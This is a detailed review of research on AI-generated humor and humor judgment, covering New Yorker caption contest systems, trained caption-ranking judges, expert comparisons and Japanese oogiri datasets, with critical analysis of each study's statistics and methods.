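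The researchers then removed parts of the system to measure their effects. When GPT-4o received only the image, it won 20.2% of comparisons with the top ten. Adding a written description of the scene gave the biggest improvement, raising the win rate to 50.6%. Adding the list of conflicts raised it to 57.4%, and adding the associations raised it to 66.4%. With the description and the associations but no list of conflicts, the system won only 34.4%, well below the 50.6% it won with the description alone. Free association seems to have led the system away from the cartoon unless it already had a joke to develop.

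The underlying model mattered even more. With LLaVA-1.5, a small model from the same family that Zhang and colleagues used, the full HOMER system won only 10.2% of the time against the top ten.

HOMER's 66.4% result depends on GPT-5's judgments, so it doesn't prove that AI now writes better captions than the contest's best entrants. GPT-5 agreed with the crowd on 73.5% of pairs of human captions. The main worry is that it may systematically prefer text written by language models, which would inflate HOMER's result. A check that uses only human captions can't detect that preference. Random errors are less of a concern because they would pull the result toward 50% and understate HOMER's performance.

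GPT-5 also distinguished surprisingly little between human captions of very different rank. HOMER's win rate rose by only ten points when its opponents dropped from the top ten to around rank 1,000. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that implies GPT-5 would prefer a top-ten caption to one near rank 1,000 about 62% of the time. GPT-4o, given only the image and the description, did about as well against the top ten (50.6%) as against rank 1,000 (53.6%). If GPT-5 shared the contest crowd's taste, both systems should have won much less often against the top ten than against captions near rank 1,000.

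Shang and colleagues also report the chance that at least one of five captions beats the human one, which reaches 89.2% against the top ten. Judging errors inflate this figure. Suppose all five captions are worse than the human caption and the judge gets each comparison wrong 26.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one caption will still "win" 79% of the time.

In a human test, 20 people rated captions from seven AI methods on a scale from 1 to 5. HOMER averaged 3.54 on cartoons from Zhang and colleagues' collection, and the next best method averaged 3.16. On a second set of New Yorker cartoons the gap was wider, at 3.31 to 2.56. The 5,600 ratings work out to 40 cartoons, though an appendix gives the number of raters as 12, which does not divide evenly into 5,600. The results are good evidence that people prefer HOMER's captions to those of rival methods. But the raters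 saw no human captions, so only GPT-5 has compared HOMER's captions with the contestants'.

### Training on an AI judge's choices

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, replaced the audience with a language model during training as well. They had two large models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six personas such as a cynic and an absurdist. They used an LLM judge, Llama 3.3-70B, to rank the jokes for each prompt, then trained a smaller model with 7 billion weights to imitate the top ten. On 400 new prompts, the same judge ranked the smaller model third of 15, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

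DPO did not improve on SFT alone. The researchers made 6,000 pairs by matching jokes from the judge's top five with jokes from its bottom five, but the DPO model was rated 1,124, compared with 1,128 for SFT alone. A four-point gap on that scale means each model would win about half the time. A second method, which imitated all 24 jokes but gave better ones more weight, did worse, at 1,071. A few very good jokes had raised the average for each prompt so much that most of the others counted as below average, so training mainly taught the model what to avoid.

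Ajayi and Mitra conclude that preference training adds little once the SFT examples are good enough. Their setup makes that outcome likely, though, because the same judge chose the SFT examples, labeled the DPO pairs and scored the final test. The pairs contained hardly any information about the judge's taste that the model hadn't already received. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the pairs came from human votes and the starting captions were poor, so DPO had more to improve.

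Oddly, both experiments found that training on human jokes could lower a model's score. Ajayi and Mitra gave their SFT model further training on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653, a gap at which the earlier version would win about 92% of the time. They attribute the drop to the difference between stand-up and written jokes. But captions are written jokes, and SFT on human captions also lowered the win rate in Zhang and colleagues' test. Small models may copy the surface of human jokes and miss the point, or LLM judges may give lower scores to the human style itself. Blind ratings by people would settle which explanation is right, at least for these models.

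The evidence that the judge shares people's taste comes from a sample too small to show much either way. Three people compared 60 pairs of jokes, and the judge matched their majority on 35 of them (58.3%). Ajayi and Mitra call this well above chance, but if every comparison had a winner, random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

They also checked the leaderboard with a second judge, Qwen 2.5-72B, which put 98 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order. *HumorRank* reports similarly close agreement between the same two judges. The ranking is therefore unlikely to result from one judge's quirks, but the judges could share a bias. *Cards Against LLMs* (2026) found that language models agree with one another about humor considerably more than they agree with people.

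### Captions and jokes in front of people

Audiences have often rated AI humor well, though usually in comparison with weaker human jokes than the New Yorker's top ten. *Think you're funny?* (Gersema, 2024) describes a University of Southern California study in which people found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those of ordinary people. In *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi), 174 participants rated AI jokes about as highly as human ones. They rated the AI jokes higher when they didn't know the source, so telling participants which jokes came from a machine will bias the ratings against those jokes.

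Other studies compared AI with stronger human writers. *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (Toplyn and Amir, 2025) measured an audience's laughter and found that jokes from Witscript, Toplyn's own system, got as much laughter as a professional writer's jokes. Laughter is harder to fake out of politeness than a rating on a form, but the study compared Witscript with only one writer.

*AI Humor Generation* (2025) is closer to the caption contest. Its system analyzes an image, looks for possible angles and writes 30 captions. A language model in the role of a "Gen-Z humor expert" then picks the best five, which makes the method best-of-N with an LLM judge. People rated these captions against the most upvoted Instagram comments on the same images, and the AI captions scored 0.08 lower on a 5-point scale. The paper describes the two as equally funny because the difference just missed the usual threshold for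 statistical significance (p = 0.053), but a result that close is weak evidence of equality. The human comments were probably slightly funnier, though a gap of 0.08 would be hard for any reader to notice.

A study of memes suggests that people may still be better than AI at producing the funniest work. The researchers came from KTH Royal Institute of Technology, LMU Munich and TU Darmstadt, according to Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows*. They compared memes made by people, by AI and by the two working together. AI memes had the highest average ratings, but the funniest individual memes were human, as Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Funny?* reports. A system that rarely fails can have a high average and still produce nothing that would win a contest with 6,000 entries.

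The most direct test is to enter the contest. The Pudding (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a description of one week's cartoon and submitted one of the captions it produced: "No, this is the line for the rat race." It came 184th, in the top 2%. Since this was only one of GPT-3's captions for the cartoon, we can't infer much from its rank about the model's typical output. But the rating came from the contest's own voters, who had no way of knowing that a machine wrote the caption.

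## Predicting which caption the New Yorker crowd prefers

A model that can tell which of two captions readers preferred could be used to judge captions in best-of-N and RLHF. It is easier to test than a caption writer because researchers can check its choices against existing votes. Accuracy on the New Yorker contest ranges from about 50%, which is guessing, to 82%. Much of that variation depends on whose preference counts as the right answer and how far apart the two captions are.

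### Editors' picks and crowd favorites

Most later work builds on a ranking task from *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022). For each of 704 cartoons, the researchers paired each of the three finalists with another entry, after filtering out obviously weak ones. For the cartoon of the office meeting with giant coffee cups, one pair is "Can you please pass the cow?" and "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous." For some contests with reader ratings, they also made pairs from highly rated captions that the editors had not chosen. They reported accuracy separately for the editors' picks and these crowd favorites.

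Three people, including two of the paper's authors, each judged 100 pairs while looking at the cartoons. GPT-4 and GPT-3 read descriptions of them written by people.

| Judge | Editors' picks | Crowd favorites |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 64.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4, given five solved examples | 68.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 69.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3, given five solved examples | 54.8% | 55.1% |
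| T5-11B, fine-tuned on captions alone | 64.5% | 59.4% |

The people agreed with the crowd much more often than with the editors. About four-fifths of the pairs contain an editors' pick (three for each of 704 cartoons, out of roughly 2,650 pairs), so the 83.7% agreement with the crowd probably comes from only about 60 answers. Its standard error is about 5 percentage points, but the 19-point gap is more than three standard errors.

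The last row is surprising because T5-11B, an older Google model, matched the editors' choices as often as people who could see the drawings, even though it received no information about the cartoons. Finalists must differ from other entries in wording or style, and a model can detect those differences without understanding how a caption fits its cartoon.

Fine-tuning on about 1,600 pairs raised GPT-3's accuracy by 15 points on editors' picks and by 10 on crowd favorites. Most of the training pairs had an editors' pick as the right answer, which may be why accuracy rose more on those picks.

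### A judge trained on 5,580 pairs

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* replaced the editors' picks with readers' rankings and introduced a harder comparison. Its wide-gap test pairs a caption ranked 1 to 10 with one ranked 1,000 to 1,009. The narrow-gap test pairs a caption ranked 30 to 39 with one ranked 300 to 309. In a contest with 6,000 entries, both captions in a narrow-gap pair are in roughly the top 5%. The researchers trained on 279 cartoons, tested on another 100, and tried four ways of improving GPT-4o's choices.

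They first corrected the descriptions, because GPT-4o was judging the captions from text. Of 379 descriptions GPT-4o had written, 89 contained errors. One described two tourists looking at a map at the foot of a pyramid, but the drawing showed someone selling a woman a hot dog. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) reprints two captions for what appears to be the same cartoon: "I'll admit, the grill marks really could pass for hieroglyphs" and "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?" Neither makes sense without the hot dog. Reviewers pointed out the errors and GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions, which raised its wide-gap accuracy from 70% to 73%.

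Next, the researchers had o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, explain why each caption was funny. The prompt called every caption the winner, so the explanations did not reveal which one readers had preferred. With these explanations, GPT-4o reached 76%. Explanations that GPT-4o wrote itself lowered its score to 71%. A humor expert found that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke, so GPT-4o often chose the wrong caption even with good explanations of both.

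The third attempt used personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. The nine personas included a white female lawyer in her 50s who had grown up in New York with the magazine, a literature student, and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor. GPT-4o scored 73.5% without a persona, 76.5% as the lawyer and 73.5% as Mankoff. This test used 200 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the best of nine personas could easily score 3 points higher by chance. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse with every persona, scoring between 58% and 67%, compared with 70% without one.

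Finally, the researchers used the votes to train GPT-4o, through supervised fine-tuning, to pick the better caption in a pair. They formed ten wide-gap and ten narrow-gap pairs for each training cartoon, 5,580 in all. The fine-tuned model reached 82.4% accuracy on the wide-gap test and 63.2% on the narrow-gap test. Without this training, GPT-4o reached 67.3% and 53.9%, even with the best persona, five solved examples and o1-preview's explanations.

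That 67.3% is well below the 76.5% that GPT-4o scored on the 200 pairs. The reported standard errors imply that the full test had about 1,000 pairs, so the lower figure is more reliable. It also changes the relative importance of the steps. The early gains of 3 points could be mostly chance if those tests also had only 200 pairs, while training on votes added about 15 points.

Explanations and corrected descriptions still helped a little after training. The trained model's best score was 82.4%, which fell to 79.4% without the explanations and to 81.3% with the original descriptions. Fewer than a quarter of the descriptions had needed correction, so the gain on those cartoons may have been closer to 5 points.

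Personas may have failed because this crowd's taste is hard to put into words. Across 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria captured community votes least well and the selections of editors and juries best. They also found that the criteria tended to miss more of a preference when more people were judging. A short description of a typical reader gives a model even less information than a list of criteria, whereas each training pair condenses hundreds of ratings.

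The trained judge may still rely partly on style, as T5-11B did. Training a version on the captions alone would show how much, but every reported version also received the descriptions. The narrow-gap score matters more for best-of-N once the caption writer is good. With a narrow-gap score of 63.2%, the judge would reject weak candidates far more reliably than it would find the best of several strong ones.

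### The comparison with experts

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* describes its result in the abstract as matching "world-renowned human experts." The researchers recruited five well-known caption contest figures, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts. The experts averaged 78% on wide-gap pairs and 61.6% on narrow-gap pairs, slightly below the trained model. Their majority vote scored 84% and 66%, slightly above the model.

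Mankoff, the best expert, scored 85.3% and 68%, higher than the model's 82.4% and 63.2%. The researchers also report in their main text that he did better, but in the caption of the table that lists these scores, they write that the model outperforms the best expert.

The experts and the model also judged different pairs. Each expert saw two pairs from each of 50 contests: the top caption against the one ranked 1,000th, and the 30th against the 300th. The model's wide-gap pairs could include any caption from the top ten, so the experts probably had a slightly easier test. (Mankoff's score doesn't fit this account. No whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 85.33%, but 128 out of 150 does, and the reported standard error also implies 150 pairs.)

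The reported standard error of the experts' average, 2.6 points, is too low because it was calculated as if all 250 answers were independent, and the experts tended to make the same mistakes. Two experts chose the same caption 77% of the time, compared with about 66% if their errors had been unrelated. Accounting for this raises the standard error to about 4 points, nearly as large as the model's 4.4-point lead.

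A more basic problem with the comparison is that the experts were asked to choose the funniest caption, not to predict which one readers had preferred. The model had trained on thousands of the readers' choices. The comparison therefore shows that the model predicts the crowd's ranking about as well as an average expert's own taste does, which is useful but doesn't make it an expert judge of humor. Experts trying to guess the readers' choice might have scored higher.

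The experts saw the cartoons, while the model read corrected descriptions of them. It is hard to say which side this helped, because a description leaves out expressions and drawing style but includes what is odd about the scene, which the experts had to notice for themselves.

### Teaching a model to reason like a captionist

The project at Koç University took a different approach. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained models that look at the cartoon itself. Their method, Incongruity-Resolution Supervision (IRS), takes its name from the incongruity-resolution theory of jokes. They applied it to three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images, in three stages:

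1. **Background reading.** The model continued its general training on 6.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly half came from a podcast about the caption contest, and most of the rest from other cartoon podcasts, commentary, books on caption writing and general web text.
2. **Worked examples.** The model learned to imitate 5,163 written analyses of cartoons and captions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote the first drafts, people checked and corrected those that automatic tests had flagged, and GPT-4o revised the style.
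3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered each question three times, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In the second stage, the prompt for DeepSeek-R1 included the right answer and asked for reasoning that supported it. One example is a cartoon of a giant amoeba spilling over its airplane seat. The reasoning was that "This guy's wife lets him drink on the plane!" is funnier than "I guess that viral marketing works after all" because the first suits the drawing and the second is too abstract. A capable model could have generated an equally fluent argument for the second caption, based on the wordplay on "viral". These examples teach a model how to discuss captions, but the reasons in them may not be why readers or editors preferred one caption over the other.

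The reward in the third stage is

R = 0.4A + 0.2F + A × (0.2P + 0.2S)

A is 1 if the model chooses the right caption and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the output follows the required format. P measures how many of up to ten listed visual details appear in the reasoning. S measures how many of five style criteria the answer meets, such as everyday phrasing, wordplay and a punchline at the end. A small language model scores both P and S.

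Suppose P and S are simple proportions. A correct, well-formatted answer that mentions nine of ten details and meets four of five style criteria earns 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.94. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.2, however good the argument for it. Each question has a known answer, so this reward doesn't depend on a reward model's prediction of what people like, as the RLHF reward for the caption writers does.

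The style term probably adds little. The judge is instructed to rate the caption the model chose, and the rating counts only if the choice was right. Two correct answers to the same question choose the same caption, so they should get the same style score. In a test on the smallest model, adding the style term to the accuracy and format terms raised ranking accuracy by less than half a point, while adding the visual term raised it by nearly 3 points.

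The same model scored 64.4% with the final weights and 59.7% with equal weights for accuracy, visual details and style. Vural and colleagues compared these settings on the test questions, so the model's final score may be slightly too high.

The largest model, with 72 billion weights, did very well on the original ranking task but much less well on pairs chosen by readers' rankings:

| Model | Original ranking task | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
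|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B before IRS | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| The same model after IRS | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI's o3, without IRS | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |

IRS added about 20 points on the original task, 9 on the wide-gap test and essentially nothing on the narrow-gap test. Without any of this training, o3 did 6.5 points better on the wide-gap test, although on 350 pairs that lead is a little under two standard errors.

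This is probably because IRS mostly taught the model the taste of editors and other professionals. In most of the ranking pairs that Hessel and colleagues made, the right answer is an editors' pick, although Vural and colleagues describe the right answers as the crowd's preferences. The training data seem to have a similar mix, since they cover 736 cartoons and three finalists for each would account for 2,208 of the 2,955 ranking examples. The podcasts and books in the first stage also consist largely of professionals discussing what makes a good caption.

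Antipov's (2026) article on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Смешной мем или кринж — ИИ знает лучше вас*, reported that the model guessed readers' preferences correctly 76.1% of the time. It left out the wide-gap and narrow-gap results, which matter more to anyone who wants a model to judge this crowd's taste.

GPT-4o's 82.4% and IRS's 62.6% don't show which method is better. GPT-4o trained on pairs drawn from the same ranks as its test pairs. It is also a different model, and it read corrected descriptions of the drawings, while IRS had to interpret the drawings themselves.

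Misread drawings explain only part of the gap. Vural and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the errors by cause, and it attributed 34 of the 131 wide-gap errors to misreading the cartoon. Correcting all 34 would have raised the score only to about 72%. Training IRS on the 5,580 reader-ranked pairs would be a good way to measure how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of training labels.

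### Why the two studies' experts disagree

Vural and colleagues also tested a professional on their research team who had long experience of the contest. This expert scored 100% on the original ranking task, 60% on the wide-gap test and 40% on the narrow-gap test. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft, while the crowd prefers more accessible jokes. But the five experts in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* agreed with the crowd on 78% of wide-gap pairs, so professional taste can't be that far from the readers'.

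The simplest explanation is the small sample. The human study had 15 questions per task, and 60% and 40% are exactly 9 and 6 right answers out of 15. A score of 9 fits a true rate from about 36% to 80%, and a score of 6 fits one from about 20% to 64%. Both ranges include the averages of the five experts. Vural and colleagues write that the expert completed the same test items as the models, which could mean all 385 pairs in the original task. A perfect score on that many pairs would be hard to believe because taste plays such a large part.

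The difference between the expert's own scores, 15 out of 15 on one kind of pair and 9 out of 15 on the other, is harder to attribute to chance. If the expert had been equally accurate on both kinds, a gap that large would occur less than 2% of the time. The expert may have remembered some of the captions. The magazine prints its finalists, and someone who has followed the contest professionally for years has probably seen many of them. The expert couldn't look up answers during the test but could still have recognized a famous caption. Most captions in the wide-gap and narrow-gap tests never appeared in the magazine.

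Models may have the same advantage, because winning captions are widely available online. Vural and colleagues removed the test cartoons from the material they used in the first stage, but they couldn't control what Qwen or o3 had already learned. A test on finalists from contests held after a model's training, with experts who haven't yet seen the results, would separate judging a caption from recognizing a past winner.

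Taste probably contributes as well, since editors, unlike voters, mark down jokes that many people submitted. Differences in taste matter most when both captions are good. Professionals and readers can agree that a caption ranked 1,000th is weaker than the winner and still disagree about the 30th and the 300th. On that comparison, even the five experts agreed with the crowd only 61.6% of the time.

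Vural and colleagues also gave the questions to 21 graduate students from their research group. The students scored 65.6% on the original task, close to the 64.6% that three people scored on editors' picks in the study by Hessel and colleagues. They scored 54.7% on the wide-gap test and 52.3% on the narrow-gap test. There were only 15 questions, so a few unusual pairs would affect everyone's score, however many people took part.

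The variation in single votes also makes low scores from individuals less surprising. Suppose that a top caption gets 42% "unfunny", 34% "somewhat funny" and 24% "funny" votes, and that one near rank 1,000 gets 68%, 22% and 10%. If we draw one vote at random for each caption, the top caption gets the higher rating 45% of the time and the lower rating 17% of the time. The other 38% are ties. If we settle ties by coin toss, the top caption wins only 64% of the time, even though hundreds of votes would almost always identify it as the better one. Readers comparing two captions side by side might do somewhat better, because they can notice differences that a three-point scale hides.

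By that standard, experts who agree with the crowd 78% of the time are unusually good at predicting its preferences. They may be less influenced by mood or personal associations than most voters.

### Picking one caption from a longer list

In the caption task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, models read a description of a cartoon and pick the one top-ten caption from a list in which all the others rank around 1,000. Guessing scores 10%, which implies that the list has ten captions. GPT-4o did best, at 23%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20%, and o3-mini scored 16% even though it reasons for much longer before answering. The task has 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points and the order of the models is uncertain.

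These scores are much lower than those on pairs, but the task is harder because the good caption has to beat all nine rivals at once. We can compare the two tasks with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. If a judge prefers the good caption to each rival with odds of w to 1, it picks that caption from the list with probability w / (w + 9). A score of 23% gives a w of about 2.7, which is 73% accuracy on pairs. The 16% score corresponds to about 63%. Both are within 10 points of what the same models scored on wide-gap pairs with prompting alone. By the same formula, the fine-tuned GPT-4o's 82.4% on pairs would become about 34% on the list.

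The scores date from early 2025, and current models are much stronger. But they show that longer reasoning, which was then greatly improving results in mathematics, did little to help models judge captions. On the benchmark's object-counting task, by contrast, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o 6.5%.

### Simulated voters

Even if one persona adds little, a whole population of them might do better. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for running surveys on simulated people. It holds 34,907 backstories, each several paragraphs long, which a language model wrote in response to interview questions about a person's life. A researcher can select a group with a particular mix of ages, incomes or political views, then have a model answer questions as each person.

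Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two captions 20 times for each of 49 cartoons. When it was given backstories, the majority of its choices matched the caption the crowd preferred for 29 cartoons (59.2%), compared with 25 (51%) when it was given short demographic descriptions. A difference of four cartoons could easily be due to chance. The individual choices are stronger evidence that backstories help. Backstories raised the average share of choices for the crowd's preferred caption from 52% to 59.8%, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 3.2 to 12.8 points.

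However, the backstories did not produce anything like independent voters. If each simulated voter independently had a 59.8% chance of being right on every cartoon, a majority of 20 would be right about 81% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.2% of the time, no more often than a single simulated voter. The voters must therefore have made largely the same mistakes, as might be expected when one model writes all the answers. The five human experts also shared some errors, but their majority beat their individual average by 6 points on wide-gap pairs.

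Yu and colleagues used the task from Hessel and colleagues, so many of the answers scored as correct were probably editors' picks. A simulated population that imitated ordinary readers perfectly would lose points on those pairs. Testing the platform on pairs ranked by readers would be fairer. Researchers could also use the public vote counts for a harder test, checking whether simulated voters split over divisive captions in the same proportions as real ones.

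## Japanese oogiri: hidden and visible votes, and what human raters value

Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt or a picture with one funny line. One prompt asks about a world without writing, and a winning answer was "There's an event where they just burn a mountain in Kyoto." Every August, people in Kyoto light bonfires on the hills in the shape of giant Chinese characters, which in a world without writing would just be fires. As with caption A, the reader has to fill in what the joke leaves out.

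Several Japanese websites run oogiri as a contest in which users submit answers and vote on them. Some sites show the running vote counts and others hide them.

### The Oogiri-GO dataset

*A Causality-aware Paradigm for Evaluating Creativity of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes Oogiri-GO, a dataset of more than 130,000 samples in Japanese, Chinese and English. Each sample pairs a prompt with one answer, and in two-thirds of them the prompt is a picture without text. The samples come from Bokete, a Japanese oogiri site, and from social networks such as Twitter and Weibo. About 78% include a count of likes. The same number of likes means different things on Weibo and Bokete because their audiences differ in size and perhaps in national taste, so the counts are most useful for comparing answers to the same prompt.

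The researchers had already used the dataset to train a model with a method they call Creative Leap-of-Thought. They first used SFT on exercises in writing a funny answer, picking the funny answer from a list, and ranking answers. The model then wrote new answers that linked seemingly unrelated ideas, and the researchers trained it further on the best ones. Likes can supply the correct order for a ranking exercise, but in the writing exercises the model only gets answers to imitate.

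*人間と LLM の “面白さ”の感性は一致するのか？* (坂部, 金 and 小町, 2025) tested whether models could pick the real oogiri answer to a picture from three options. The other two were a machine-written description of the picture and a caption from another picture. GPT-4 scored 19.3% and the trained model 41.8%. Guessing would score 33%, so GPT-4 must have tended to pick one of the wrong options, perhaps the plain description. The test measures whether a model can recognize a joke, which is much easier than predicting which of two jokes people will like.

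Huang and colleagues have themselves since criticized such tests. In one of their examples, a model could choose "Alarm clock" over "Fish" only because it is more unusual. Their newer test counts how many attempts a model needs to produce an answer that works the same way as a good human one.

### Visible and hidden votes

Bokete users can read others' answers and see the current vote counts before they post or vote. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, point out that this can favor early answers and lead voters to follow the crowd (herding).

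Herding can turn small early differences into large ones. Suppose two equally funny answers each start with one vote, and each new voter picks an answer with probability equal to its current share of the votes. In the long run every split is equally likely, so half the time one answer ends up with more than three-quarters of the votes. If 1,000 people voted independently instead, each answer would usually get between 47% and 53%. Real voters also read the answers, so the effect on Bokete is surely weaker than in this example.

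Another site, Oogiri-Chaya, hides other people's answers during submission and hides the vote counts during voting. This means players can't copy a popular answer, early answers can't collect votes before the others arrive, and voters can't be swayed by a running total.

Some biases could remain, because voters may read the first few answers in a list of a hundred more carefully or recognize a friend's style. Sakabe and colleagues argue that a low count on Oogiri-Chaya shows "with a high degree of certainty" that voters found the answer unfunny. That seems too strong, because some voters may not have read the answer or may have liked another one slightly more.

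Measuring how strong herding is on Bokete takes a randomized experiment, in which researchers add early votes to some posts and not to others. Comparing the two sites wouldn't show this, because their users and prompts differ too.

### Fresh ratings of old answers

Sakabe and colleagues tested whether new readers would agree with the votes. They chose 200 prompts from Oogiri-GO and Oogiri-Chaya, half text and half pictures, and collected eight answers to each. Three were human answers, one with the most votes, one with an average number and one with the fewest. Another was the winning answer to an unrelated prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote a deliberately serious answer, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a humorous one.

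Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy and overall funniness. "Empathy" means how easily a reader can relate to the answer or imagine the situation and the feelings in it. Each person rated only one of the eight answers to any prompt. The AI models then rated the same answers by the same criteria.

| Answer | Novelty (people) | Empathy (people) | Funniness (people) | Funniness (GPT-4.1) |
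|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 2.63 | 2.62 | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Average votes | 2.32 | 2.10 | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Fewest votes | 2.14 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Winner from an unrelated prompt | 2.38 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 2.41 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 1.37 | 2.02 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.28 | 1.86 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.28 | 2.05 | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.23 | 1.83 | 1.50 | 2.79 |

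The three human answers rank in the same order by human rating as by votes. Ratings fall by about two-thirds of a point at each step, or roughly ten standard errors. If the ratings follow bell curves, the answer with the most votes would be rated above the one with the fewest on about 92% of prompts, and above the one with average votes on about 76%.

So the votes reflect a preference that new readers share, even if herding distorts some of the counts. But the researchers chose prompts with very popular winners, which makes agreement more likely. They also pooled the results from Bokete and Oogiri-Chaya. Separate results for each site would help show whether visible counts make votes a worse guide to what new readers like.

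The AI answers scored between the human answers with average votes and those with the fewest. The average-vote answer is a fairer comparison than the winning one, because each model wrote one answer per prompt, while the winning human answer had beaten at least nine others, and at least 99 on Oogiri-Chaya. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.11 below the average-vote answers, a gap that could be due to chance. These models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

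In an earlier study by the same group, 坂部 and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human raters scored Claude's answer above the site's winning answer on 70 of 250 prompts, and GPT-4o's on 61. The models' answers averaged over 30 Japanese characters, compared with 13 for the winning answers.

### Relatable answers and novel ones

Sakabe and colleagues report that people's funniness ratings correlated most strongly with their empathy ratings, while those of all three AI judges correlated most strongly with novelty. When ratings are averaged for each of the eight kinds of answer, people's funniness ratings correlate at 0.85 with empathy and 0.56 with novelty, while GPT-4.1's correlate at 0.25 with empathy and 0.90 with novelty.

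The winners from unrelated prompts account for some of this difference. People found them fairly novel but the least funny of all, because they made no sense as answers. GPT-4.1 rated them almost as funny as the human answers with the fewest votes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 3.29 out of 4.

However, the serious answers may account for much of the AI judges' apparent preference for novelty. GPT-4.1 gave them very low scores for both novelty (1.20) and funniness (1.40), and one extreme group alone can produce a high correlation. Without the serious answers, GPT-4.1's average funniness scores correlate at 0.03 with novelty and 0.96 with empathy. Claude Sonnet 4's averages then also correlate more strongly with empathy than with novelty, though Gemini's do not.

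This doesn't refute the finding, because seven averages can't show how a judge rates individual answers. A simple way to check the finding would be to repeat the analysis of individual answers without the serious ones. The human result looks more secure, because the correlation with empathy rises to 0.98 without the serious answers.

Even so, the human correlation doesn't show that relatability makes people laugh. The same person gave both scores, and someone who has just laughed at an answer may be more willing to call it relatable. Understanding an answer could also raise both scores, since a reader who doesn't know about the Kyoto bonfires can't picture the scene or get the joke. Novelty varied much less than empathy among the three human answers, perhaps because most contestants try to be original, so it had less room to affect the ratings.

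An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could make an answer more relatable while keeping its central idea, then ask one group to rate how funny the original is and another to rate the new version. If relatability causes laughter, the new version should be rated funnier on average. A third group could rate how relatable and novel each version is, so that rating funniness doesn't affect those scores.

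The AI judges agreed poorly with people about individual answers. The correlations between their funniness rankings and people's were 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of four human ratings is noisy, so even a perfect judge's correlation would be below 1. But GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.45 on the serious answers and only 0.03 on the human answers with the most votes. It could partly tell which serious answers people found unintentionally funny, but not which of the top-voted jokes they preferred.

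The AI judges ranked the three human answers with 51% to 54% accuracy. This is probably the share of pairs ordered correctly, because the judges' average scores for the three answers are too close together for them to get the full order right half the time. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

坂部 and colleagues give examples of these disagreements, with answers scored from 0 to 10. The Kyoto answer got 8.2 from people, 5 from GPT-4o and 3 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another prompt asked for a mishap at a "dark hotpot", a stew to which guests add secret ingredients with the lights off. People gave "The curry lost" 2.8, and both models gave it 8.

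### Three votes for ninety answers

*Oogiri-Master* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from a third site, Oogiri Sogo, which also hides the counts during voting. It includes only the 908 prompts with at least 100 votes each, which have 82,536 answers in total, or about 91 per prompt.

Each user of the site can cast up to three votes per prompt and may give more than one to the same answer, according to *Who Laughs with Whom?*, a follow-up by the same group (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2026). Users don't rate answers one by one, although the original paper's abstract describes about 100 people rating the funniness of the answers to each prompt. A prompt receives 172 votes on average, so it has between 57 and 172 voters. The average answer gets 1.8 votes and the winner 10.3, while a typical caption in the New Yorker contest gets around a hundred ratings.

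With so few votes, the counts are a poor measure of most answers. An answer that would average two votes if the contest were repeated many times gets none about 14% of the time. An answer that every voter ranks fourth also gets none. The difference between a winner and an answer with no votes is more reliable, and the researchers mainly used such extremes.

The researchers compared the top three answers to each prompt, which averaged 8.5 votes, with three that received none. The successful answers were slightly shorter, at 14 characters instead of 16, and reused more words from the prompt. The predictability of the wording made little difference. The biggest difference was in "perspective shift", a change of viewpoint that sets up the punchline. If scores for this quality follow bell curves, a successful answer would score higher than one with no votes in about 64% of pairs. However, GPT-5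 did the scoring and may have given higher marks for perspective shift to answers it judged funny.

The researchers also built a benchmark of 600 questions. Some asked whether an answer was funny, and others asked for the funniest of two, three or four answers. The wrong options were either answers that got no votes or successful answers to other prompts. They also gave the questions to crowd workers and took the majority choice of 21 people for each question.

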